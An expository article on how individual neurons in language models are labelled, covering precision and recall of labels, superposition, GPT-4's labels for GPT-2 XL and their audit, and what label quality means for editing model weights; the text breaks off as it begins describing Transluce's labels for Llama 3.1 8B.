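# How precisely single neurons in language models can be labelled, and what that means for editing weights

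## How a neuron is labelled and how a weight edit changes it

A language model is a program that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. Small models have millions of weights and large ones many billions, and nobody records what any single weight is for. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what happens inside the model. One of its older methods is to pick a single unit of the network, called a neuron, collect the texts on which it is most active, and describe in a few words what those texts have in common. That description, such as "days of the week" or "words for colours", is the neuron's label.

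*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) lists safety assessments, bias detection and model editing as possible uses for neuron labels. Model editing means permanently changing a few chosen weights so that one aspect of the model's behaviour changes and the rest stays the same. An editor could use a trustworthy label to choose those weights. How trustworthy the label has to be depends on how the neuron affects the rest of the model, which is a matter of fairly simple arithmetic.

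### What one neuron adds

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running state, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds its results to the numbers in this state, first through an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token's state at a time. After the last layer, the model compares the state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best get the highest probabilities.

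The neurons that researchers label sit inside the MLP block. Write x for the state that enters the block. The block multiplies x by a matrix of weights W₁, applies a simple function σ to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The b terms are constants. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron. Call the row of neuron i wᵢ. The neuron's activation on this token is a single number:

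aᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

It is large when the state resembles the pattern in wᵢ and, with ReLU, zero when the resemblance is too weak. Each neuron also owns one column of W₂, its output vector dᵢ. Multiplying out the second matrix gives a plain sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁(x)·d₁ + a₂(x)·d₂ + … + b₂

So neuron i adds aᵢ(x)·dᵢ to the running state, where dᵢ is a fixed direction and aᵢ(x) sets how much of it is added. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes this as a memory in which wᵢ is a key that the state can match and dᵢ is the value that a match retrieves.

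Many newer models use a gated version of the block, in which each neuron has two reading rows, gᵢ and uᵢ. Its activation is the product aᵢ(x) = SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x), where SiLU is a smoothed relative of ReLU. The sum over neurons stays the same, as Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. But the product can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. Whether a neuron "fires" on a token is therefore partly a convention. Some researchers count every activation above zero, while others count only the highest few per cent.

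In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematical model with 1.54 billion weights and 28 layers. Its running state holds 1,536 numbers per token, and each MLP block has 8,960 neurons, or 250,880 in all. Setting one neuron's output vector to zero changes 1,536 weights, about one in a million. Removing the whole neuron, including its reading rows, changes 4,608 weights but has the same effect on the model's behaviour, because a neuron affects the rest of the model only through its output vector.

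### Why a neuron often has several meanings

A neuron is easy to label if it responds to only one kind of thing, as some do. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an accurate label would have to list all four.

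Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the best-known explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use the word feature for a property of the input that the network represents, and assume each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose there are two dimensions and three features to store, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Three features cannot each have an axis of their own, but they can each have a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart like the spokes of a wheel:

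- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

A colour with amounts r, g and b becomes the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its amount. Its first coordinate is r − g/2 − b/2 and its second is (√3/2)(g − b). Someone who looked only at the largest values of the first coordinate would label it "red". That label would be correct but incomplete, because green and blue also change the coordinate, each by half as much as red and in the opposite direction.

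Storage of this kind loses information. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a medium salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0). If no colour may contain more than two of the three primaries, salmon is not a possible input, so the point can only represent dark red. This is why sparsity, the condition that few features are present at once, matters so much to the theory.

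Reading the features back means measuring how far the stored point lies along each direction and setting negative results to zero, as ReLU does. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for green and blue, so only red is left after ReLU. Red and green together give 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so ReLU leaves the right two features at half strength. All three at full strength cancel to (0, 0), so every result is 0. Elhage and colleagues use the term interference for the −1/2 that each active feature adds to the other two results. A network that stores features this way has to work despite interference or filter it out.

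The problem is less severe in many dimensions than in two. If the overlap between two unit directions is the size of their dot product, the largest overlap among three directions in a plane is at least 1/2. The same formula, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues quote as the Welch–Rankin bound, gives a minimum of only about 0.024 for ten times as many directions as dimensions in a space the size of Qwen's running state. Trained networks do store more features than they have dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important while features were often present together. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon.

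That demonstration used toy networks. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and finding polysemantic neurons does not prove it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Bricken and colleagues show why with a network of one neuron that can only be on or off. Four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts the next token perfectly for A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though superposition is impossible with only one neuron. Editing a polysemantic neuron poses the same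 problem whichever explanation is correct, but the difference matters to anyone hoping to solve that problem by giving the model more neurons or by forcing fewer of them to fire at once.

### Why researchers label neurons all the same

Even if features can lie in any direction, single neurons are worth studying because of the function σ. No axis is special in the running state. Rotating the whole space, and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that read from it, would change what the individual coordinates mean but not what the model computes. Inside the MLP block, a rotation does change what the network computes, because σ acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair of values (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

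Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes a privileged basis for this reason. They say that training encourages features to line up with such axes but does not guarantee it. The privileged axes are those of the neuron activations, measured before the block's second weight matrix, and not those of the block's output, measured after it.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the distinction greatly affects the size of circuits. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that produces a given behaviour; the behaviour they studied was making a verb agree with its subject in the model Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each circuit by ablating everything outside it. Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed value, either zero or the unit's average over many texts. They used the average because zero can put the model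 in a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use. Circuits built from neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the block's output. They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the difference.

The main alternative to labelling neurons is to learn better units. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features, drawn from a dictionary that can be much larger than the number of neurons. "Feature" here usually means one dictionary entry, which is a learned direction with a number for how strongly it is present. These features also have flaws, and their lead over neurons may be small. Ye and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could detect concepts such as sentiment from each kind of unit in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, one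 of Google's small open models. SAE features reached an accuracy of 0.846 and plain neurons 0.827. An untrained transformer with random weights reached 0.798, so the test separates good units from bad ones only weakly, and the similar scores for neurons and SAE features are weak evidence that neurons are good units.

### A label as a prediction

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, say that a label should approximate, in words a person can understand, the function from inputs to the neuron's activation. A label is then a prediction that the neuron will fire on inputs that fit the description and not on others, so it can be wrong.

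Such a prediction can fail in two directions, and each has its own measure:

- Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron fires.
- Recall is the share of inputs on which the neuron fires that fit the label.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate precision and recall with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "pet" has perfect precision and recall. The label "dog" is too narrow. It has perfect precision, because the neuron fires on every dog, but its recall is two thirds, because the neuron also fires on the cat. The label "animal" is too broad. It has perfect recall, but its precision is one half, because the neuron fires on only three of the six animals. Neither measure alone is enough to identify the right label. A popular way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate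 the neuron most and ask whether the label fits, which measures recall on those inputs but not precision.

Labelling errors are easier to miss with language. Huang and colleagues examined a neuron labelled "days of the week". It fired in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday, as expected, but did not fire on "Thursday" in another sentence, which lowers the label's precision. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which lowers the label's recall. Across 300 of the best-rated labels in their sample, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. Such scores depend on the test inputs and the threshold for firing. For example, a weekday label would score higher on a test set where half the inputs contain weekdays than on ordinary text.

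If a neuron's label has low precision, the neuron is often inactive when the concept is present. Other parts of the model handle the concept on those inputs, so editing the neuron doesn't change the old behaviour there. If the label has low recall, the neuron is also active on inputs the label doesn't describe, and the edit changes the model's state on those too. Tests based on the label will miss any damage this causes.

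### A worked example

Suppose a neuron carries the label "A". It fires at strength 2 on every token about A, and these make up 1 per cent of ordinary text. It also fires at strength 1 on tokens about an unrelated topic B, which make up 4 per cent. It is inactive on everything else. An editor wants the model to stop whatever this neuron does for A, and sets its output vector to zero. Every token on which the neuron was active then loses a contribution whose size is the activation times the length of the output vector. Taking that length as 1:

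| Tokens | Share of text | Activation | Average change per token of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| About A | 1% | 2 | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 |
| About B | 4% | 1 | 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 |
| All others | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.06 |

The edit changes the running state on 5 per cent of tokens, while the label covers only 1 per cent. B accounts for two thirds of the summed change (0.04 of 0.06).

The label has perfect precision, since the neuron fires on every A token, but its recall is only 20 per cent. An editor who checked the label against the neuron's strongest activations would not discover the low recall, because the top 1 per cent of tokens are all about A and leave out the neuron's weak but common uses.

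The two-thirds figure is a limited measure of the harm an edit does. It adds up plain sizes; if the sizes are squared first, as in many error measures, A and B are equal at 0.04 each. It also measures how far the running state moves, not how much the output suffers. Later layers may depend on this direction heavily or hardly at all when the text is about B, so only a test of behaviour can show how much harm the edit does. Small disturbances can also grow. Koltcov and colleagues point out that a model which always picks the most probable token will produce different text from the first changed choice onward, since each token becomes input for the next.

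### Why steering can be more selective than an edit

A gentler edit to the output vector does not improve the balance between A and B. Let the editor replace dᵢ with any other vector d′. The block's output then changes by

aᵢ(x)·(d′ − dᵢ)

on every input x. The editor chooses the bracket. The factor in front of it comes from the input and from reading weights that the edit leaves alone, so A tokens always receive twice the change of B tokens, and B tokens always receive some. Halving the output vector instead of deleting it halves the effect on both. The same holds for edits to many neurons at once: if W₂ becomes W₂ + ΔW, the output changes by ΔW times the full list of activations, whatever input produced them.

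Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector to the running state, and leaves the weights as they are. Koltcov and colleagues write that editing an output vector "implements a conditionally activated steering vector". In an edit, the condition is the neuron's own activation, which the editor has to accept with all its faults. In steering, the operator chooses the condition, such as certain conversations, certain tokens, or a signal from a separate detector.

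The condition can even be the strength of the neuron's activation. In the worked example, a rule that removes the neuron's contribution only when its activation exceeds 1.5 would remove it on every A token and on no B token. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested a rule of this kind on several language models in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. For each concept, they computed the average and spread of a unit's activations and intervened only inside the resulting range. One unit in a Llama model was typically in the middle of its range on science and technology news, higher on stories mixing technology with business, and lower on stories that touched on sport or world affairs. Compared with switching the whole unit off, limiting the intervention to the range reduced the harm to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 on the Llama model. Their units are coordinates of a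 layer's hidden state, not neurons inside an MLP block, so the numbers may not apply to MLP neurons. The ranges also overlap heavily for units less strongly tied to any concept.

A permanent edit could imitate the rule, but only by changing more than the output vector. With ReLU, one could overwrite a second neuron, giving it the same reading weights as the labelled one, a constant that is lower by 1, and an output vector of −2dᵢ. The second neuron would then fire at strength 1 on A and not at all on B, so the two neurons' contributions would cancel on A, while B would keep its original contribution. The model would lose whatever the second neuron did before, and the method fails if A and B activate the first neuron about equally strongly.

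### Three separate claims

People may use "the neuron for A" to make any of three claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and none follows from the others.

The weakest claim behind a label is that it predicts when the neuron fires. Precision and recall test this claim, and measuring them doesn't require changing the model. In Huang and colleagues' terms, they can show that a neuron encodes a concept, but not whether the model uses it there. A neuron could fire on every mention of the concept and nothing else while its output vector points in a direction that no later layer uses.

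The claim that a neuron causes a behaviour is stronger than the claim that its label predicts its firing, and it needs an intervention to support it. The simplest intervention is ablation. Huang and colleagues propose a more exacting test, which swaps activations between two inputs. Suppose a neuron is labelled "years", and the model correctly completes sentences like "The year after 2023 is". The experimenter runs the model on that sentence but gives the neuron the activation it had when the sentence said 2000 instead of 2023. If the neuron alone carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024, the neuron does not carry the year by itself, however well its label predicts its firing. Huang and colleagues connect this test with editing, because changing neurons that merely encode a concept will not change the model's behaviour. Finding the parts of a model on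 which a behaviour depends is called localization.

An editor needs to know that a permanent change to the neuron's weights will do what the editor intended and nothing else. Causal evidence is not enough to establish this. The neuron in the worked example may well cause the behaviour for A, but deleting its output vector would still disturb B. The edit may also achieve less than an experiment on a few prompts suggested, because other parts of a model can compensate for a disabled component, which researchers call the hydra effect. Barez and colleagues list this effect among the reasons why correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control.

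Three tests apply to the edit itself. Edit success is whether the new behaviour appears on the target prompt, generality is whether it also appears on rephrasings of that prompt, and locality is whether unrelated behaviour stays the same. For example, if an edit is meant to change the model's answer for the capital of Japan, the model should give the new answer to the original question and to rephrasings of it, and should still place Japan in Asia.

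A good score on one test can mean little without the others. RAVEL, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues used, tests interventions on a model's internal units that are meant to change one attribute of an entity. It scores separately how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same (locality). An intervention that does nothing would have perfect locality. Interventions on SAE features in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.985 on locality and 0.002 on changing the target attribute.

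## GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL

OpenAI published the best-known set of neuron labels in May 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion weights. Both models are now old, and the results cover only one labeller and one labelled model. OpenAI also released the labels' scores and the underlying activations, so outsiders could check the labels. In September 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether the best labels predict when a neuron fires, and whether the labelled neurons cause behaviour that depends on the concept in the label.

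### How GPT-4 wrote and scored a label

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team began by running 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of GPT-2's training data through GPT-2 XL and recording every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then picked the five excerpts that contained its highest activations.

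They then gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on it. They set negative activations to zero and converted the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10 to make the list easier to read, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains. GPT-4 answered with a short description. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of neuron 131 in layer 5, which GPT-4 described as responding to citations. The neuron was active on a reference to the Testament of Moses that included chapter and verse numbers.

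To check a label, the team gave it to GPT-4 again, this time with excerpts but without their activations. GPT-4 had to predict the activation on each token from the label alone, a step they called simulation. The label's score is the correlation between the two lists of numbers:

score = corr(predicted activations, actual activations)

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 0. The prediction 0, 0, 5, 0 has a correlation of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The prediction 0, 10, 10, 0 has one false alarm and a correlation of 0.58.

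Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may contain no strong activation to predict. According to Huang and colleagues, the published scores therefore use five excerpts with top activations and five random excerpts for each neuron.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in their course notes. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. It then compares this change with the one that results from fixing the neuron at its average activation:

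ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

The ablation score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations do no better than the neuron's average activation. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. From even a perfect ablation score, an editor could learn only that the label is good enough to reconstruct when and how strongly the neuron activates, not what the neuron does to the output.

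### Most of the labels scored poorly

The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which draws on the same data. OpenAI reported a score of at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 in the released data, or about one in 180. Lee and colleagues found that the thousand highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, and average scores fell with depth.

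Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4 write new labels for a smaller sample of neurons, and scored them with a cheaper simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. With OpenAI's original prompt, neurons drawn at random from every layer averaged 0.12, and neurons whose published score was above 0.35 averaged only 0.23. The weaker simulator probably accounts for some of the drop. Some is also expected because the highest values of a noisy measurement tend to be lower when measured again. Yet when five of the researchers looked at the activations of neurons with published scores above 0.35 and rated GPT-4's labels from 1 to 5, the average was about 4.4. A label can therefore convince a specialist and still predict the activations poorly.

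Lee and colleagues improved the prompt, but this did not solve the problem. They replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with plain text and a short list of the most activating tokens. The change raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21 when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but made no reliable difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people, which also scored low. Scores rose with the labelling model's ability and fell as the labelled model got larger. A stronger labeller would therefore probably do better on GPT-2 XL today, but that would be little evidence of how well it would do on a large current model.

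Some of the limitations OpenAI listed matter for editing. A neuron might stand for many concepts, or for one that people have no word for, and a short label cannot capture either. The labels also describe only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could signal to later layers that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it could count sentences. The label would be the same in either case, but deleting the neuron would have quite different effects.

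Neurons may also be poor units to label. Bills and colleagues searched for directions in activation space that are easier to describe, repeatedly labelling a direction and then adjusting it to fit the activations predicted from the label. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Since the search optimised the score, part of the gain may be an artefact of the score.

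In August 2023, OpenAI reported in a note in its code repository, which Ecosyste.ms has copied, that the team had mistakenly run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the activation function σ. The median error in an activation was 0.009 in GPT-2 Small, which is probably too small to have changed many labels.

### How a wrong label can get a high score

A high score does not guarantee a correct label, as Huang and colleagues show with a made-up neuron. Suppose the neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, so its precision would be 0.50 on a test that contained the two years equally often.

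The five top excerpts all contain "2000", where the label is right. The error can only show up if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share p of all excerpts contain it, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p at one in a thousand, the probability is about 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the label and the neuron agree on all ten excerpts, and the score can be perfect. The danger is slightly smaller than this suggests, because texts that mention 2000 are more likely than others to mention 2001 too, so the top excerpts might reveal the error. But the argument applies to any label that is too broad in a way that rarely comes up in random text.

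EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes the same criticism using the example of a learned feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word stop" would predict activity on every "stop" but could still reach a high correlation. EleutherAI concludes that simulation scoring is biased towards recall. The OpenAI team had also run into this problem, and in their paper they credit one author with finding a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the labels were too broad.

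Mixing top and random excerpts also lets a simulator score fairly well by predicting which excerpts activate the neuron, without predicting which tokens in them do. For example, a neuron might fire at strength 10 on one token in eight in the five top excerpts, and not at all in the random ones. If a simulator predicted 1.25 (the average) for every token in the top excerpts and 0 for every token in the others, its predictions would have a correlation of 0.26 with the real activations, well above the average of 0.15 for GPT-4's labels.

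*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that, on 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, an idealised predictor that works only at the level of whole excerpts scored higher than GPT-4's simulations. The published score alone therefore cannot show that a label picks out the right tokens. The labels do contain information, however. When the study shuffled them among the neurons, another simulator's score fell to 0.017, and that simulator did better with the correct label on 334 of the 400 neurons.

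### An audit of the best labels

Huang and colleagues drew their 300 labels at random from those that scored at least 0.8, so the audit covers only about the top 0.5 per cent of neurons. They tested each label with two sets of sentences. For precision, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and to write a sentence around each. For recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95 per cent of the sentences valid, and removed mistakes and ambiguous cases. One neuron labelled "color-related words" fired in a sentence about a sky in shades of violet and pink and in one about a woman opening a bakery, but not in one about a garden in shades of magenta.

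The average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 give an F1 score of 0.56, which is their harmonic mean. Pairing labels with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels were far better than chance. Huang and colleagues still thought it risky to rely on them for other tasks.

The recall figure depends heavily on the audit's rule that any activation above zero counts as firing. Under this rule, weak activations count as much as strong ones, so every weak response to something outside the label lowers recall. In the earlier worked example, the label's recall would rise from 20 per cent to 100 per cent if only activations above 1.5 counted. OpenAI claimed only that a high-scoring label accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", so the audit held the labels to a stricter standard than OpenAI did. The stricter standard makes some sense for editing weights, because changing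 a neuron's output vector also changes what the neuron adds when it is weakly active.

The same rule also inflates the precision figure, because even a tiny activation on a fitting word counts as a success, and one active token is enough for a phrase of several tokens. A higher threshold could only lower precision. On the other hand, the test gave each word on GPT-3.5's list the same weight. A colour neuron that activates on "red" and "blue" but not on "magenta" would do better on ordinary text, where "magenta" is rare.

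Among the 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and GPT-4's own score was −0.1, so a higher score did not mean a better label. This is partly because all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the quantities hardly varies. Labels scoring 0.9 may still be better than labels scoring 0.2, but an editor could not have found the most reliable of these 300 by raising the cut-off above 0.8.

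Some of the errors followed a pattern. The "days of the week" neuron often failed to fire on weekdays that did not follow the word "on", and it fired consistently on "Google" or "Facebook" when they did, so the label left out the preposition. In at least 6 of 100 labels with recall errors, the neuron also fired on the opposite of the labelled concept. A neuron for "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to "drastic" and "enormous" as to "negligible" and "tiny". Deleting it to alter how the model handles small changes would have interfered with large ones too. Labels about spelling or other matters of form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

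In most of the recall errors, though, the neuron fired on text that was unrelated to the label but had its own theme, as expected of a polysemantic neuron. Newer labelling systems such as *NeuronScope* (2026) try to address this by describing a neuron in several parts.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether several neurons with similar labels predict a concept better than one. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations that tries to detect whether the text fits the label, and compared it with a probe on random neurons from a given layer:

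| Number of neurons | F1, neurons with similar labels | F1, random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

With 16 neurons, choosing them by label worked hardly better than choosing them at random. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller groups already contained the most relevant neurons. But the 16 random neurons did well, which also suggests that information about these concepts is spread widely across a layer. If so, editing the few neurons with the right label would leave most of that information in place.

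### Labels that need explaining themselves

Some labels are hard to test because their meaning is unclear. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to" or a variant of it. Huang and colleagues quote "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food, or both. Another label, "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", might mean words that begin with those two letters, or words with any negative prefix, such as "un-" and "in-".

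Many other labels name a general concept and then narrow it, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This label doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Suppose the neuron fires only on periods, and a test contains ten periods, five question marks and five exclamation marks. The label's precision is 1 if it means only periods, but 0.5 if it means all sentence-ending punctuation.

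People clear up such doubts by asking each other what they meant, but a reader can't do that with a stored label. Huang and colleagues consider restricting labels to more exact English, but point out that readers would then need training to understand them, and that a programming language might serve better. A precise label would also have to include the neuron's function. Huang and colleagues note that a neuron in the first layer may detect a number while one in a middle layer compares two numbers, even if both are labelled "numerical values".

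### The top examples depend on the text

All of GPT-4's labels are based on top-activating excerpts from a single body of text. Two years earlier, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that such excerpts can suggest quite different concepts for the same neuron in different datasets. BERT is an older Google model that turns sentences into lists of numbers instead of continuing them.

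The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The most activating sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events, or at least began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set looked coherent, and someone who had seen only one would have labelled the neuron confidently.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. The annotators did not know whether a set contained a neuron's top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets and only 14 per cent of the random sets, so the patterns were not just imagined. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

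The main explanation is how BERT arranges sentences. The four datasets occupy separate regions of its activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each dataset. Sentences close together in this space also tend to have similar meanings, so the top ten may share a topic because they are neighbours rather than because the neuron tracks that topic. Annotators also contributed to the problem, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

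The "neurons" in this study are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final state, not MLP neurons. Random directions gave much the same results as the coordinates, as one would expect if the coordinate axes have no special status there. MLP neurons do have privileged axes, so they might be less prone to the illusion. Some of BERT's directions were also meaningful. For 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. Chance alone would produce such a trend in a single dataset for only 1.7 per cent of pairs.

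*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests two ways to avoid the illusion. One is to study neurons that promote a particular next token, which are more likely to behave the same way everywhere. The other is to draw examples from varied texts, though even this can fail if a neuron's strongest activations occur in only one kind of text. OpenAI took its excerpts from GPT-2's training data, which is much more varied than a set of Quora questions, but still warns in its summary that high-scoring labels could do very badly on text unlike the text used to write them. Someone editing a model to change its behaviour on legal documents, for example, would have to check the label on legal documents.

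### Swapping activations to test for causes

To test whether the labelled neurons cause any behaviour, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, their name for the swap of activations described earlier. If b is the input the model runs on, and z is the activation of neuron i on another input s, the swap succeeds when the model gives the answer that belongs to s:

output(b, with aᵢ set to z) = output(s)

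The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the model, after the intervention, gives the answer the label predicts. In the earlier example, the neuron gets its activation for 2000 while the model completes "The year after 2023 is". Any answer other than 2001 counts as a failure, even if the intervention changed the answer from 2024.

The experiments covered six groups of concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, which account for about 27 per cent of all the labels. Each group had two tasks. For numbers, GPT-2 XL had to convert miles to kilometres in one task and compare two years in the other. For locations, it had to name a country's capital or the city where a landmark stands. Huang and colleagues used only words for which the model already gave the right answer, and tested 256 pairs of inputs per task.

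Since they expected a concept to be spread over many neurons, they swapped whole groups at once, from 1 per cent of a layer's neurons up to all of them. They chose the neurons in three ways:

- by label, taking those with the highest scores for a label about the concept
- at random
- by token-activation correlation, taking those most active on the relevant words in the test inputs and least active on the other words

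On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as the random ones. The labels beat random choice only for numbers. Choosing neurons by token-activation correlation did much better than both on all tasks. This method had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves, but an editor could do the same. Someone looking for neurons that matter for a concept would have done better to measure activations on a few dozen relevant sentences than to search GPT-4's labels for the concept.

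This comparison puts the labels for rarer concepts at some disadvantage. Only 0.3 per cent of all labels concern time expressions, so in an average layer even the smallest selection, 1 per cent of the neurons, must have included many neurons with labels about something else. This does not explain the result for verbs, which make up 9 per cent of the labels.

Huang and colleagues saw a strong effect when they swapped every neuron in the first layer, but in the middle and later layers they had to swap several consecutive layers together to see one. The top 20 per cent of first-layer neurons by correlation produced 80 per cent of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons. They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted, although a later study of state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B did find single neurons that change the model's behaviour.

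Huang and colleagues conclude that someone who used GPT-4's labels to choose which weights to edit would do about as well as someone who chose neurons at random. They infer this from swapping activations and did not edit any weights. The inference is reasonable, since an edit also works by changing what neurons contribute. But the swap is a demanding test, because it succeeds only if the chosen neurons carry enough information to replace one specific answer with another, whereas an editor may only want to weaken a behaviour. A swap also acts at one position in a sentence, while a weight edit acts on every token that activates the neuron. Editing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels could therefore have a larger effect than the swaps suggest, both on the intended behaviour and on everything else those neurons do.

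## Labels with several parts, and labels based on a neuron's effects

Research since the 2023 audit suggests that GPT-4's labels are imprecise for two reasons. GPT-4 seems to have described some simple neurons badly, and a better labeller would produce better labels for these. Other neurons seem to respond to too many things for any short description, so an editor needs a different kind of label for them.

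### A better labeller for Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024, the non-profit research lab Transluce published labels for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. Its method, described in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), followed the outline of OpenAI's, but Transluce trained both the labeller and the simulator for the task and gave the labeller many attempts.

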